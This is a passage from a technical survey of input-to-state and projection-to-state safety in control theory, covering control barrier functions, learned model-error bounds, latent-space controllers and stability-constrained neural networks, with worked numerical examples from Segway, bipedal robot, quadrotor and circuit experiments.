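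A safe set is input-to-state safe (ISSf) if there is a class K function γ such that the larger set

h ≥ −γ(sup|d|)

is forward invariant for every disturbance up to some size limit. Romdlony and Jayawardhana had introduced the notion in 2016 in terms of avoiding a set of unsafe states. Kolathaya and Ames keep the size limit in the definition because a very large disturbance would enlarge the set so much that the guarantee would be of little interest.

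They also show how to obtain the property from an ordinary CBF. Let B be the rate at which h changes per unit of input. The controller must now achieve dh/dt ≥ −kh + εB² without a disturbance, where ε is a positive constant. A disturbance added to the command can subtract at most |B||d|, and εB² − |B||d| is never less than −d²/(4ε). Therefore

dh/dt ≥ −kh − d²/(4ε),

and the enlarged set is h ≥ −sup|d|²/(4εk). Doubling ε halves the possible excursion, at the price of larger commands.

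In the example, the controller u = −x² corresponds to ε = 1 and k = 1, and gives x ≤ 2 + sup|d|²/4. This bound is loose. A constant disturbance of 6 moves the state only to 2.36, while the bound is 11.

### The floor on h

In 2020, Taylor and colleagues replaced d with the projected disturbance to obtain projection-to-state safety (PSSf). With h as the projection, δ is the difference between the actual dh/dt and the model's prediction. If the controller keeps the predicted dh/dt at or above −kh, then

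dh/dt ≥ −kh − sup|δ|.

Let z = h + sup|δ|/k. The inequality becomes dz/dt ≥ −kz, so z(t) ≥ e^(−kt)z(0), which means

h(t) ≥ −sup|δ|/k + e^(−kt)(h(0) + sup|δ|/k).

If the system starts inside the safe set, the last term is positive, so h never falls below −sup|δ|/k. With k = 5, reducing the worst error from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this lower bound from −0.1 to −0.02.

The floor is in the units of h, so its physical meaning depends on the barrier. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, limited a Segway's pitch angle θ and pitch rate ω with

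h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − cω²),

where θ_e is the balanced angle and c sets the weight of the pitch rate. Suppose that θ_max is 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. A floor of −0.02 then allows the Segway to lean up to 21 degrees from balance, and a floor of −0.1 allows 31 degrees.

A larger k reduces the bound on how far the system can leave the safe set, but it also lets the system approach the edge faster, so the filter intervenes later and more sharply. This may also increase δ, because the model error usually depends on the command.

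### Why safety needs less from a projection than stability does

PSS requires a dynamic projection, which must be large whenever the state is far from the equilibrium. For safety, Taylor and colleagues require only that the projection preserve the safe set. A function h_Π of the projected state is a compatible projection for h if there are extended class K∞ functions σ₁ and σ₂ with

σ₁(h(x)) ≤ h_Π(Π(x)) ≤ σ₂(h(x)).

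Because σ₁ and σ₂ preserve the sign of h, a state is safe exactly when its projection is safe. If the projected system satisfies h_Π ≥ −γ(sup|δ|), the upper bound gives h(x) ≥ σ₂⁻¹(−γ(sup|δ|)), which defines the enlarged safe set for the full system. When Π is h itself, both bounds are equalities, so the bound on h_Π needs no conversion.

The pitch ellipse, for example, ignores the Segway's position and forward speed, which don't matter for the pitch limit. Such a projection would be useless for proving stability, because it can't distinguish a Segway balanced at its target from one balanced a kilometre away.

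This freedom makes δ harder to bound. In the stability case, δ is bounded because an invariant sublevel set of V confines the whole state. But a Segway can speed up indefinitely without leaving its pitch ellipse. If its model error grows with speed, δ is unbounded on the safe set, and the engineer needs a separate bound on the speed.

### The Segway experiments

In 2019, Taylor and colleagues adapted DaCLyF, their episodic learning algorithm, from Lyapunov functions to barriers. Their Segway model has four state variables (position, velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate) and one motor. In simulation, they changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 per cent but did not give the controller the new values. h fell below zero twice with a filter that relied on the original model, but stayed positive after ten episodes of learning. On a physical Segway with a limit on pitch rate, three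 training runs were enough to prevent a violation on the same velocity profile.

In 2020, Taylor and colleagues added a position limit, requiring a simulated Segway to stay within one metre of its starting point. No simple formula determines whether a moving Segway can still stop in time, so at every time step the program simulated an emergency controller from the current state and computed the barrier function h from the result. The simulator included input delay, sensor noise and state estimation. On hardware, the barrier was an ellipse in pitch angle and pitch rate, and the desired motion would have quickly tipped the Segway over without the filter.

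After training, they ran the Segway once more with the learned controller and calculated δ along that run with and without the learned correction to the model. The correction reduced the largest |δ| both in simulation and on hardware, which raised the floor. The recorded h never fell below either floor. Taylor and colleagues call these floors conservative because each is calculated as if |δ| stayed at its largest value throughout the run.

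Both values of δ come from one path, so comparing them measures only the improvement in prediction, not how large the error would have become if the system had run under the uncorrected controller.

### Measured and guaranteed bounds on δ

Taylor and colleagues took the worst δ in these experiments from the completed run. That value bounds how far h could have fallen in that run, but by then they had already recorded h. Bounding a future run with their theorem requires a limit on δ at every state the system might visit, and one run covers only a single curve through a four-dimensional state space.

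An adversary can easily push the error above the largest measured value. If that value is 0.1 and k = 5, the floor is −0.02. Suppose the adversary adds 0.2 to the motor command at a state where each unit of command changes h at a rate of 2. This raises the possible error from 0.1 to 0.5, and the floor returns to −0.1, its value before learning, even though every measurement was correct.

Even without an adversary, a single run is weak evidence of how large the error can get. If runs differ only by chance, the next one has a 50% chance of containing a larger error. After 99 runs, the chance that the next one exceeds them all is 1%. These probabilities don't apply to an adversary, because he doesn't draw his disturbances from the same distribution.

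Taylor and colleagues list methods for quantifying the worst projected disturbance from data as future work.

### AMBER-3M on stepping stones

*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applied PSSf to AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot 137 cm tall and weighing 22 kg. Its model has five joint angles but only four motors, and its feet are points, so it has to cross a row of stones in a continuous dynamic gait.

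Two barriers, one for each side, keep the swinging foot within a permitted horizontal distance of the stone's centre. This distance is large at the start of a step and shrinks to half the stone's width at landing.

These barriers depend on position, while the motors act on acceleration, so the torque does not appear in dh/dt. The filter uses h_e = dh/dt + ch, where c is a positive constant, because the torque appears in dh_e/dt. If h and h_e both start at zero or above, the earlier argument gives h_e ≥ −sup|δ|/k, where δ is the error in the predicted dh_e/dt. The same argument applied to h then gives h ≥ −sup|δ|/(ck).

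**Learning δ without separating its parts.** As before, δ = aᵀu + b. With four motors, separating a from b takes at least five sufficiently different torque vectors at nearby states. A walking robot can't supply them, because steady walking requires a particular pattern of torques, and very different ones could damage the machine. The data therefore contain roughly one torque vector for each state, which isn't enough to determine a and b separately.

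Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fitting only the total, δ(x) = a(x)ᵀk(x) + b(x), where k(x) is the current controller. As in DaCLyF, they fit a network to the recorded errors and add its estimate to the filter. The new filter produces different torques, which changes δ, so they repeat the procedure.

Repeating the learning episodes may not improve the estimate. Suppose a system has a single motor, and at the edge of the safe set the model predicts dh/dt = u while in truth dh/dt = su − 1. If δ̂ is the current estimate of the model's error, the smallest input that satisfies the filter's safety condition is u = −δ̂. The error measured in the next episode is then (1 − s)δ̂ − 1, so each episode multiplies the estimate's distance from the correct value by 1 − s. For s = 0.7, 30 per cent of the distance remains after each episode. For s = 2.5, the distance grows by half each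 time and alternates in sign. In this example, learning fails if the motor is more than twice as strong as the model predicts. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave the convergence of their algorithm to future work.

In simulation, the robot's limbs had ten times the modelled inertia, and the stones were 4 cm wide. Without learning, the foot landed up to 2.0 cm outside the permitted range, and the robot missed a stone and fell. Three episodes of learning reduced the worst violation to 0.3 cm. A filter without learning that subtracts a fixed bound on δ from the predicted rate kept the foot within the limits, but the robot walked badly, with harsh foot strikes and a bent torso.

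On the real robot, the model error came from joint friction and inexact mass and inertia values. Two episodes reduced the worst barrier violation from 9.2 cm to 1.9 cm, and the robot crossed the stones. The controller assumed stones 8 cm wide, while the physical stones were 10 cm wide to allow for the remaining error. If they were centred on their targets, this added 1 cm on each side, which would not cover a 1.9 cm violation at landing. But the barrier also applies earlier in the step, when a violation need not cause a fall.

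The team trained with mean absolute error because it is robust to outliers. But the floor on h depends on the largest error, and an adversary would look for the state where it occurs. For example, an estimate that is perfect at 999 states and wrong by 0.5 at one has a mean error of 0.0005, but if k = 5 its floor is still −0.1.

### Bounding δ before deployment

The fixed-bound filter in the AMBER-3M simulation is the simplest way to guarantee safety. If |δ| never exceeds the bound, the original safe set is forward invariant. Later work tries to reduce the filter's loss of performance or to justify the bound with data.

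*Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig) assumes that the error δ satisfies |δ| ≤ ρ and designs the filter for the smaller set h ≥ ρ. With α(h) = kh, the error can then push h down to ρ − ρ/k. This is not below zero if k ≥ 1, so the system is safe before it has learned anything. As the system runs, a Bayesian regression estimates δ and its uncertainty from the last 0.2 seconds of data, and the filter relies more on the estimate as the uncertainty falls. The learned correction is always zero at the edge of the original safe set, so a bad estimate cannot relax the condition there.

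They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a true mass of 1 kg and a modelled mass of 0.96 kg, using ρ = 0.5. At rest, the smaller set allows angles up to 127 degrees from hanging straight down, while the original set allows up to 180. The learned filter let the pendulum use the full range without leaving the safe set. The published parameters imply that ρ = 0.5 covers the mass error throughout the safe set for torques up to 30 newton-metres, but leaves no margin for an attack at that torque.

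Conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a stated probability. It tests a fitted model on fresh data and takes, say, the 90th percentile of the errors as the bound. The next error is below this bound with a probability of about 90 per cent if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) bounds model error in this way over a finite time horizon and uses the bound in Lyapunov and barrier controllers.

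Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, use Bayesian ranges instead. They learn a system's energy function from data and set separate failure probabilities for the barrier built from it and for the equations of motion. If each is 5 per cent, the overall guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent. They tested the filter on a mass oscillating on a spring. The guarantee depends on the assumed prior distribution as well as the data.

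*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) gives both kinds of guarantee for one robot-arm controller. If the designer knows in advance how fast the disturbance can change, the safe set is invariant with certainty. If a conformal estimate replaces that knowledge, the guarantee holds only with the chosen probability and requires exchangeable data, an assumption that an adversary breaks by changing tactics after the data are collected.

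Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, tested a conformal bound on a 38-gram quadrotor flying between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network learned the effect of the wind during flight, and the filter allowed for an error interval with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The quadrotor was outside its safe set for 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the time, depending on how they trained the network. With two adaptive filters that used simpler models, it was outside for about 53 per cent of the time. With a robust filter that did no learning, it was outside for 0.06 per cent of the time, but it stayed an average of 27 cm from the obstacles' safety boundary, compared with 12 to 18 cm for the learned versions.

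The flights used an approximate interval, narrower than the one given by Pan and colleagues' theorem, which requires Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics and the trajectories. The 90 per cent coverage also applies to a single prediction, so the chance that ten independent predictions all hold is about 35 per cent. Because the interval came from about one second of recent data, an adversary could wait for it to narrow in a steady wind and then change the wind abruptly.

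If the barrier function h is learned, a lower bound on h proves safety only where h correctly separates safe states from unsafe ones. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* addresses this with piecewise linear networks, and obtains a deterministic guarantee from sampled single steps and a Lipschitz bound. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics, then the controller, then the barrier. The barrier is trained on emergency manoeuvres simulated with the learned dynamics, so an error in the dynamics can also misplace the edge of the safe set. The paper's analysis tracks the error from each of the three parts.

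**Doing without a known bound.** Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, prove forward invariance under bounded disturbances whose size the designer does not know. They add a reciprocal term to the barrier condition. A simple condition of this type is

dh/dt ≥ −kh + c/h,

where the last term grows without limit as h approaches zero. With k = 5 and c = 0.01, an error of 0.5 leaves h above 0.017, and an error of 5 leaves it above 0.0019. But at that second level the filter must command a predicted rise in h at a rate of about 5, enough to cancel the disturbance. The motor's strength then sets the limit, and an adversary who can push harder than the motor can still drive the system out of the safe set.

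## A soft puppet and a repeated task: projections that lose information

PSS relies on a projection that is small only when the state is small, as Taylor and colleagues require. Learned models of complicated bodies usually don't meet this requirement. For example, a camera that tracks 117 points on a plush toy records 351 coordinates, and a network that compresses them to six has to give some different poses the same code.

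Two papers treat the information lost in a projection as another disturbance in an ISS bound. In *Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics*, Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026) control a high-dimensional body through a compressed model of its mechanics. In *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control*, Wu, Cao and Cao (2026) improve performance on a repeated task from one attempt to the next, using actuators that cannot produce every correction.

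### Three meanings of "projection"

In PSS, a projection turns the state into a few numbers, such as the value of V.

In Friedl and colleagues' work, a projection maps every pose of the body to a pose on a learned surface, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The projection discards any displacement off the surface, however large, so a badly bent body can project onto exactly the desired pose.

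The controller that Wu and colleagues use projects corrections rather than states. It replaces a requested change in the output with a nearby change that the actuators can produce, and the projection residual is the difference between the two.

### Learning the mechanics of a body in fewer dimensions

Friedl and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder E turns the body's n coordinates q into a shorter list of d latent coordinates z, and the decoder D turns those back into a full pose. Their design guarantees that E(D(z)) = z for every z, so D(E(q)) is a projection onto the surface of poses that the decoder can produce.

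Other networks learn the masses, damping and potential energy of a mechanical system with only d coordinates. The masses are always positive, and the reduced system conserves energy when there is no damping or outside force. The controller encodes both the measured and the desired motion, then computes a latent force. It does this by adding the force that the reduced model predicts is needed for the desired motion to a spring-and-damper correction for the remaining error. The controller uses the encoder's derivative to convert the latent force into forces on the real body.

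Two disturbances enter the latent equations. The dynamic modelling error comes from wrong masses, damping or potential energy in the reduced model. The projection alignment error arises when the encoder mixes motion along the surface with motion off it. Its size depends on the angle α between the two kinds of motion, measured with the body's true masses. For states on the surface, this error is zero when α is 90 degrees.

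A body with two coordinates, q₁ and q₂, each with mass 1, shows the effect. Let the decoder produce the pose (z, 0) and the encoder compute z = q₁ + aq₂. Decoding and re-encoding returns z for any a, so the autoencoder meets its constraint. But if the controller computes a latent force f, the encoder's derivative turns it into a force f on q₁ and af on q₂, and z accelerates at (1 + a²)f instead of f. An outside force h on q₂ also adds ah to the latent acceleration. Here a equals cot α. With a = 0.5, α is about 63 degrees, the controller accelerates z 25 per cent more than intended, and half of any outside force on q₂ is added to the latent acceleration. Friedl and colleagues' general bounds have the same form, with one term proportional to cot² α and two to cot α.

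### What the ISS theorem covers

Let x be the latent error, which combines the errors in latent position and velocity, and let Δ be the sum of the two disturbances. Friedl and colleagues prove local exponential ISS:

|x(t)| ≤ c·e^(−λt)|x(0)| + γ sup|Δ|,

with positive constants c, λ and γ, for every initial error in some neighbourhood of zero. The proof uses an energy-like Lyapunov function with a small extra term that multiplies the position error by the velocity error. Energy alone would not be enough, because damping removes energy only while the body moves, and a body momentarily at rest in the wrong pose would show no decrease.

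The theorem requires the state to stay in a bounded region near the training data and the reference motion to have bounded position, velocity and acceleration. The disturbance must be small enough that the states where the Lyapunov function might rise fit inside an invariant sublevel set within that region. The controller must be able to apply a force to every coordinate of the body.

Friedl and colleagues obtain the limit on Δ from the fact that smooth functions are bounded on a compact region. That proves a limit exists but doesn't give its value. A low training loss suggests only that Δ is small near the training data.

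A second theorem gives the same kind of bound for the body's projection onto the learned surface. The curvature of the encoder adds a disturbance to this projection when the reference moves, even if the reduced model is perfect. ISS for the body itself is only a conjecture. The remaining n − d dimensions can move without changing the latent coordinates, so the latent controller does not respond to that motion. Friedl and colleagues expect it to stay bounded because the unmodelled parts of many soft bodies settle by themselves or are held in place by physical constraints.

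### The pendulum and the puppet

The simulated test system has 15 coordinates, reduced to three. It consists of a three-link pendulum and a separate mesh of masses and springs with 12 coordinates. A nonlinear change of variables hides which coordinates belong to which part. The pendulum starts at angles of up to 90 degrees, while the mesh starts within about a centimetre of its resting position.

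During training, α approached 90 degrees, so the network largely removed the alignment error without explicit instruction. Friedl and colleagues could check this because they knew the simulated masses. With an unknown body, nobody can measure α directly.

The learned controller then had to reach ten random target poses. It settled more accurately than a spring-and-damper controller without a model, which left a steady error. On circular paths, the learned controller followed the pendulum's motion closely but not the mesh's. Projecting the reference onto the learned surface beforehand made little difference. The most accurate controller combined the learned model's predicted forces with spring-and-damper feedback on all 15 coordinates. This restores feedback on the discarded motion without modeling it, but requires an actuator for every coordinate.

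The mesh was small, damped and unconnected to the pendulum, so the information the reduction dropped was harmless by construction. The test does not show what happens when the dropped motion is large or unstable.

For the hardware test, a humanoid robot held a plush monkey suspended by strings. The robot could command three angular velocities of its hand, and the network reduced the monkey's 351 coordinates to six. The training data were 18 ten-second recordings, all starting from the same pose, that combined three directions of rotation with six speed profiles. The team took three target poses from separate recordings, so each was known to be reachable, and chose those farthest from the starting pose. The controller brought the monkey to rest at each target, and its commands went to zero on arrival.

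The result is impressive for a soft object with no analytical model, but it does not test the ISS theorem. With three inputs for six latent coordinates, the robot cannot produce every latent force the controller computes, and for this case Friedl and colleagues offer an expectation rather than a proof. They had no comparison controller because the usual ones need equations that nobody has for the monkey. They also report no tests with deliberate disturbances.

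### When the lost information is harmless

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, studied the same problem for latent controllers in general, without assuming a mechanical structure. Suppose V is a Lyapunov function for the latent model that decays at rate r, V changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, and ε is the largest mismatch between the encoded true motion and the latent model's prediction. Then

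dV(E(x))/dt ≤ −rV(E(x)) + Lε,

so V(E(x)) eventually falls to about Lε/r or below. In discrete time, if V shrinks by a factor q at each step, the limit is Lε/(1 − q).

This is the comparison argument from PSS, with Lε as the limit on the projected disturbance. It lacks the last step of the PSS proof, from the projection back to the state. V(E(x)) is zero at every state that the encoder maps to zero. When there are fewer latent coordinates than state variables, some of those states may be far from the equilibrium.

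Lutkus and colleagues tried the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with four state variables reduced to two. They estimated L = 25.6, ε = 0.0183 and q = 0.85, which puts the final level of V at about 3.1. Computing the effect of the mismatch on V directly, without the product Lε, gave 1.93. Both figures come from checks on a grid of points, so they are not rigorous. In the simulation, the cart and pole converged to the equilibrium and kept converging after the latent state had reached zero, which the theory could not explain.

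A two-variable example shows how badly this can go wrong:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = 0.1x₂ + d.

If the encoder keeps only z = x₁, the latent model dz/dt = z + u is exact, so ε is zero and the controller u = −2z gives a perfect latent guarantee. But x₂ grows without limit. If an adversary moves it to 0.01 and then does nothing, it reaches about 1.5 after 50 time units. If the second equation were dx₂/dt = −0.1x₂ + d instead, a constant push of 0.01 would shift x₂ by only 0.1.

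*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) formalises this distinction in a theorem for discrete-time linear systems. The theorem requires that the encoder has no redundant coordinates, that any motion which does not change the encoder's output dies out by itself, and that a state the encoder maps to zero continues to map to zero when there is no input. Under these conditions, a latent controller stabilises the latent model exactly when it stabilises the real system.

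The training method affects whether a network meets these conditions. A network whose encoder omits an unstable motion can still predict its own future codes perfectly, so a training loss that measures only those predictions does not penalize the omission. Lutkus and colleagues prove that this problem remains however many steps ahead the network predicts. Training the network to reconstruct the full state from its predictions avoids the problem, provided that the predictions extend far enough ahead and the latent space has enough dimensions to represent every motion that does not decay.

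Both approaches were tested on a simulated flexible arm with 40 state variables, balanced upright, with a single unstable bending motion. Each network was trained on 2,000 two-second runs. The controller based on reconstruction returned the arm to upright when its tip started 70 cm to the side. The network trained only to predict codes missed the unstable motion, and under its controller the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

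Friedl and colleagues' training loss includes decoded predictions over ten steps of one millisecond each. It is unknown whether this is long enough, because the theorem on the required length applies only to linear systems. Friedl and colleagues also expect the unmodelled parts of a soft body to settle. This is essentially the condition that unseen motion dies out, which they assume without proof.

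Safety requires less of an encoder, as with the Segway's pitch limit. Lutkus and colleagues simulated two vehicles with six state variables in total and kept three, the relative position (two variables) and one vehicle's heading. They chose a disturbance of size 1 that always pushed the controlled vehicle towards the other. With a barrier at a distance of 5 and a decay rate of 2, the theory allows the distance to fall at most 1/2 below that, to 4.5. In the simulation, the vehicles stayed at least 4.5 apart.

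### Practical ISS from one trial to the next

Wu and colleagues consider tasks that a machine repeats, such as a robot tracing the same path. After each trial, the controller uses the recorded errors to adjust the inputs for the next. It predicts the effect of each adjustment with a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system by linear equations in a longer list of functions of its state. The engineer fits the model beforehand and leaves it unchanged. The model need not be stable, unlike Koopman networks trained to satisfy a stability condition.

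Let e_k be the list of tracking errors in trial k, and |e_k| the largest of them. The trial number k takes the place of time, so the ISS bound limits the error from one trial to the next, but not the machine's motion within a trial. The constant remainder of practical ISS covers starting positions, sensor errors and disturbances that vary between trials.

In the simplest case the controller requests a correction of −(1 − λ)e_(k−1), which would multiply the error by λ, a number between 0 and 1. It then looks for the change of input that best produces this correction within the actuators' limits, with a small penalty for large changes. Let p be the largest projection residual over all the corrections that the controller might request. If w is the sum of p and the limits on all other errors, then

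|e_k| ≤ λ|e_(k−1)| + w,

and applying this repeatedly gives

|e_k| ≤ λ^k|e_0| + w(1 − λ^k)/(1 − λ).

Even if all the other errors, such as mistakes in the model and differences in the starting state, are zero, w is at least p, so any certificate of this form has a final error band of at least p/(1 − λ). With p = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, this minimum is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. From an initial error of 1, the successive bounds are 0.52, 0.28, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.07, and they approach 0.04. The band is wider than p because each trial adds a new residual to half of the error left from earlier trials.

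Whether the real error stays that large depends on why the correction is impossible. Suppose no actuator affects one of the outputs, and that output has an error of 0.04. In each trial, the requested correction is 0.02 and the achieved correction is zero, so the residual is always 0.02 and the error stays at 0.04.

Suppose instead that the actuators can correct any output, but by at most 0.48 per trial. With an initial error of 1, the request is 0.5, so p is again 0.02. After one trial the error is 0.52 and the next request is 0.26, which the actuators can deliver in full, so the error converges to zero. The certificate still includes 0.04 because it uses the worst residual for every trial. Recalculating p for the smaller errors that remain would remove this term.

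A smaller λ reduces the factor 1/(1 − λ) but requires larger corrections. With the same actuators and λ = 0.2, the first requested correction is 0.8 and p is 0.32, so the contribution rises to 0.4.

### Why an accurate predictor can fail

A model may predict the output well because the input hardly affects it, but such a model is useless for making corrections. Wu and colleagues therefore use the model to calculate the weakest effect that a change of input can have on the selected outputs, then subtract the possible error in that effect. If the result is zero or less, they issue no certificate.

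In their test, three models had weakest effects of about 0.058 and margins of about 0.033 after this subtraction, and passed. A fourth, with an effect of 0.010 and a margin of −0.015, was rejected. With a single input and output, the true effect could then be anywhere from −0.015 to 0.035, so the controller might adjust the input in the wrong direction. The rejection means that the data cannot support the guarantee, though the controller might still work.

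The rejected model was also a poor predictor, with a residual of 0.118 compared with 0.002 for the two best models. The claim that an accurate predictor can fail therefore rests more on the mathematical argument than on this example. In another test, a candidate with an acceptable margin of 0.033 failed because its projection term was 0.310. Its bound after one trial was 1.07 times the permitted error, so there was no guarantee that the error would stay within the range for which the certificate was computed. Two other candidates, with projection terms of 0.030 and zero, passed.

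The main simulation used a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring whose stiffness changes with displacement. The error entered the certified band of 0.1777 at trial 4, before the guaranteed trial 15, and never exceeded 0.1102 afterwards. One variant used the same accurate predictor but treated its residual error as zero when calculating the band. This produced a certified band of 0.0001, which the observed errors exceeded.

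The projection term was zero in the error budgets for the three harder test systems and in the runs that varied noise, disturbance and model mismatch. Those checks, all simulations, support the general relation between w and the size of the band, but they do not test how a correction that cannot be produced affects the final error.

To bound the model's residual error, Wu and colleagues used conformal prediction at the 96 per cent level, with 120,000 complete simulated runs for each of the harder systems. The method needs at least 24 runs at that level, and using only a small number on a real machine would usually give a wider band. As with the other conformal bounds, the guarantee does not cover an adversary who changes tactics after calibration.

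The deterministic bound does not require exchangeable runs, but an attacker who weakens the actuators changes p. In the example with λ = 0.5, cutting the largest correction from 0.48 to 0.3 raises p from 0.02 to 0.2 and its contribution to the band from 0.04 to 0.4. The error would still converge to zero, but more slowly. If the attacker disables the only actuator that affects an output, the error in that output stays where it was.

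## Neural networks built to be input-to-state stable

The Koopman model that Wu and colleagues use for their repeated task need not be stable. Engineers who want to run a learned model for a long time, or connect it to other equipment, usually need one whose errors do not keep growing. They can choose the network's equations so that every set of weights gives an ISS model, or check whether the trained weights satisfy a stability inequality. They can also penalise violations of a stability condition during training, although a penalty alone does not prove stability. Even a complete proof covers only the network, and applying it to the real system requires a further argument.

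### A circuit model that is stable for every choice of weights

Chip designers simulate a circuit before they manufacture it, and a simulation of every transistor can be prohibitively slow. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Stable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced parts of the circuit with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network gives the rate of change of the state:

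dx/dt = −x/τ + Wσ(Ax + Bu + μ) + ν

The input u contains all the voltages and currents that enter the circuit, including adversarial ones. The function σ acts on each entry separately and has a slope between 0 and 1, as max(0, r) does. The term −x/τ pulls the state toward zero, while the network term may push it away.

The model is ISS if A has full rank, as almost every matrix of its shape does, and if there is a diagonal matrix Ω with positive entries ω₁, ω₂, … such that

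Ω(AW − I/τ) + (AW − I/τ)ᵀΩ

is negative definite. To satisfy this condition, Yang and colleagues let training adjust a raw matrix A′ freely and use A = A′/(1 + ρ) in the model. A formula sets ρ just large enough for the condition to hold with a small margin κ, and sets it to zero if A′ already meets the condition with that margin. The optimiser therefore never has to deal with a constraint.

The entries of Ω also appear in the Lyapunov function,

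V(x) = xᵀPx + 2Σωᵢ∫σ(r)dr,

where P is positive definite and the i-th integral runs from 0 to the i-th entry of Ax. Training Ω along with the other weights therefore also fits the Lyapunov function to the circuit.

With one state variable, one hidden unit and τ = 1, the condition is AW < 1. If W = 3 and A′ = 2, the system without rescaling is dx/dt = −x + 3max(0, 2x + u), and any positive state grows like e^(5t) even when u = 0. For the same values, the formula gives ρ = 5 + κ, so AW = 6/(6 + κ), just below 1.

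This model is only barely ISS. With κ = 0.001, the value Yang and colleagues used, a constant input of 0.001 eventually moves the state to 18, a gain of about 18,000, and the state takes thousands of time units to settle. A trained model may be far from this extreme, but the ISS guarantee alone does not rule it out.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four circuits. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, on recorded signals and in a circuit simulator, where the model's outputs affect its own later inputs.

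| Circuit | Recorded signals, unconstrained | Recorded signals, ISS | Simulator, unconstrained | Simulator, ISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-transistor amplifier | 0.243 | 0.234 | 0.279 | 0.263 |
| Five-transistor equaliser | 0.714 | 0.805 | 3.14 | 0.939 |
| Block of 1,000 to 2,000 transistors | 2.93 | 0.031 | 15.9 | 0.250 |
| Chain of nine ageing inverters | 0.238 | 0.280 | 3.50 | 0.918 |

The equaliser and the inverter chain are the best evidence for the constraint. For both, the unconstrained models predicted the recorded signals slightly better than the constrained ones, but their errors in the simulator were more than three times as large. The gap is widest for the large block, but its unconstrained model already predicted the recorded signals poorly because training had become stuck in a local minimum. That result shows that the constraint can help training, but it provides little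 evidence about stability.

Learning the Lyapunov function also mattered. With Ω fixed as the identity matrix, the simulator error was 4.44 for the equaliser and 0.314 for the amplifier. Both errors were higher than with no constraint, although Yang and colleagues write that their constraints uniformly outperformed the baseline.

For the inverter chain, a second network adjusts the weights to account for up to ten years of wear. The rescaling comes after this adjustment, so the aged model is ISS too. But the proof doesn't cover the loop formed by a circuit model and the equipment connected to it. Covering the loop would require a small-gain test, which a model with a gain of 18,000 would usually fail.

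### Weight conditions for gated recurrent networks

Recurrent networks update their state in discrete steps. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, studied a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose next state is

x⁺ = z∘x + (1 − z)∘tanh(W_r u + U_r(f∘x) + b_r).

The symbol ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The gates z and f have entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from u and x:

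z = s(W_z u + U_z x + b_z), f = s(W_f u + U_f x + b_f), with s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

Each entry of x⁺ is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1. A state whose entries start in this range therefore stays in it for any network weights and any input. ISS also requires that the effect of the initial state fades and that small inputs have small lasting effects.

Assume that inputs and states lie between −1 and 1, and let ‖·‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. Then the largest possible value of the gate f is f̄ = s(‖[W_f U_f b_f]‖), and the GRU is ISS if

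‖U_r‖ f̄ < 1.

The bias b_r acts as a constant extra input, so strictly this is practical ISS. For incremental ISS, which compares two trajectories, a sufficient condition is

‖U_r‖(‖U_f‖/4 + f̄) < 1 − ‖U_z‖(1 + r̄)/(4(1 − z̄)),

where z̄ = s(‖[W_z U_z b_z]‖) and r̄ = tanh(‖[W_r U_r b_r]‖).

One example is a GRU with a single state variable, no biases, W_r = W_z = W_f = 0.5, U_r = 0.8, U_f = 0.5 and U_z = 0.2. Here f̄ = s(1) = 0.731, so the ISS condition becomes 0.585 < 1. The incremental condition becomes 0.685 < 0.719, so the network satisfies both. Raising U_z to 0.3 lowers the right-hand side of the incremental condition to 0.550, and the network no longer satisfies it. The network may still be incrementally ISS, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

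The proof by Bonassi and colleagues also gives the gains. In the example, the ISS gain is 2.43, so an input of up to 0.2 has a lasting effect of at most 0.49. A constant input of 0.2 moves the state to only 0.17. The bound is loose partly because the proof bounds z separately in two places. Since the new state is a weighted average, |x| shrinks whenever it exceeds 0.585|x| + 0.5|u|, which lowers the gain to 1.20 and the bound to 0.24.

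The incremental gain is much worse, at about 55. Two states between −1 and 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is useless once the inputs differ by more than 0.036. The certificate still proves that the effect of the initial state fades, but an engineer could not use it to bound the effect of a realistic attack. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norm bounds and global Lipschitz constraints.

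Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the weights violate the incremental condition, and stop training only once every layer satisfies it. The final check is a proof because it is a calculation on a finite set of weights that covers every state and input in the permitted range.

### Recurrent networks that need no check

De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a network whose next state is

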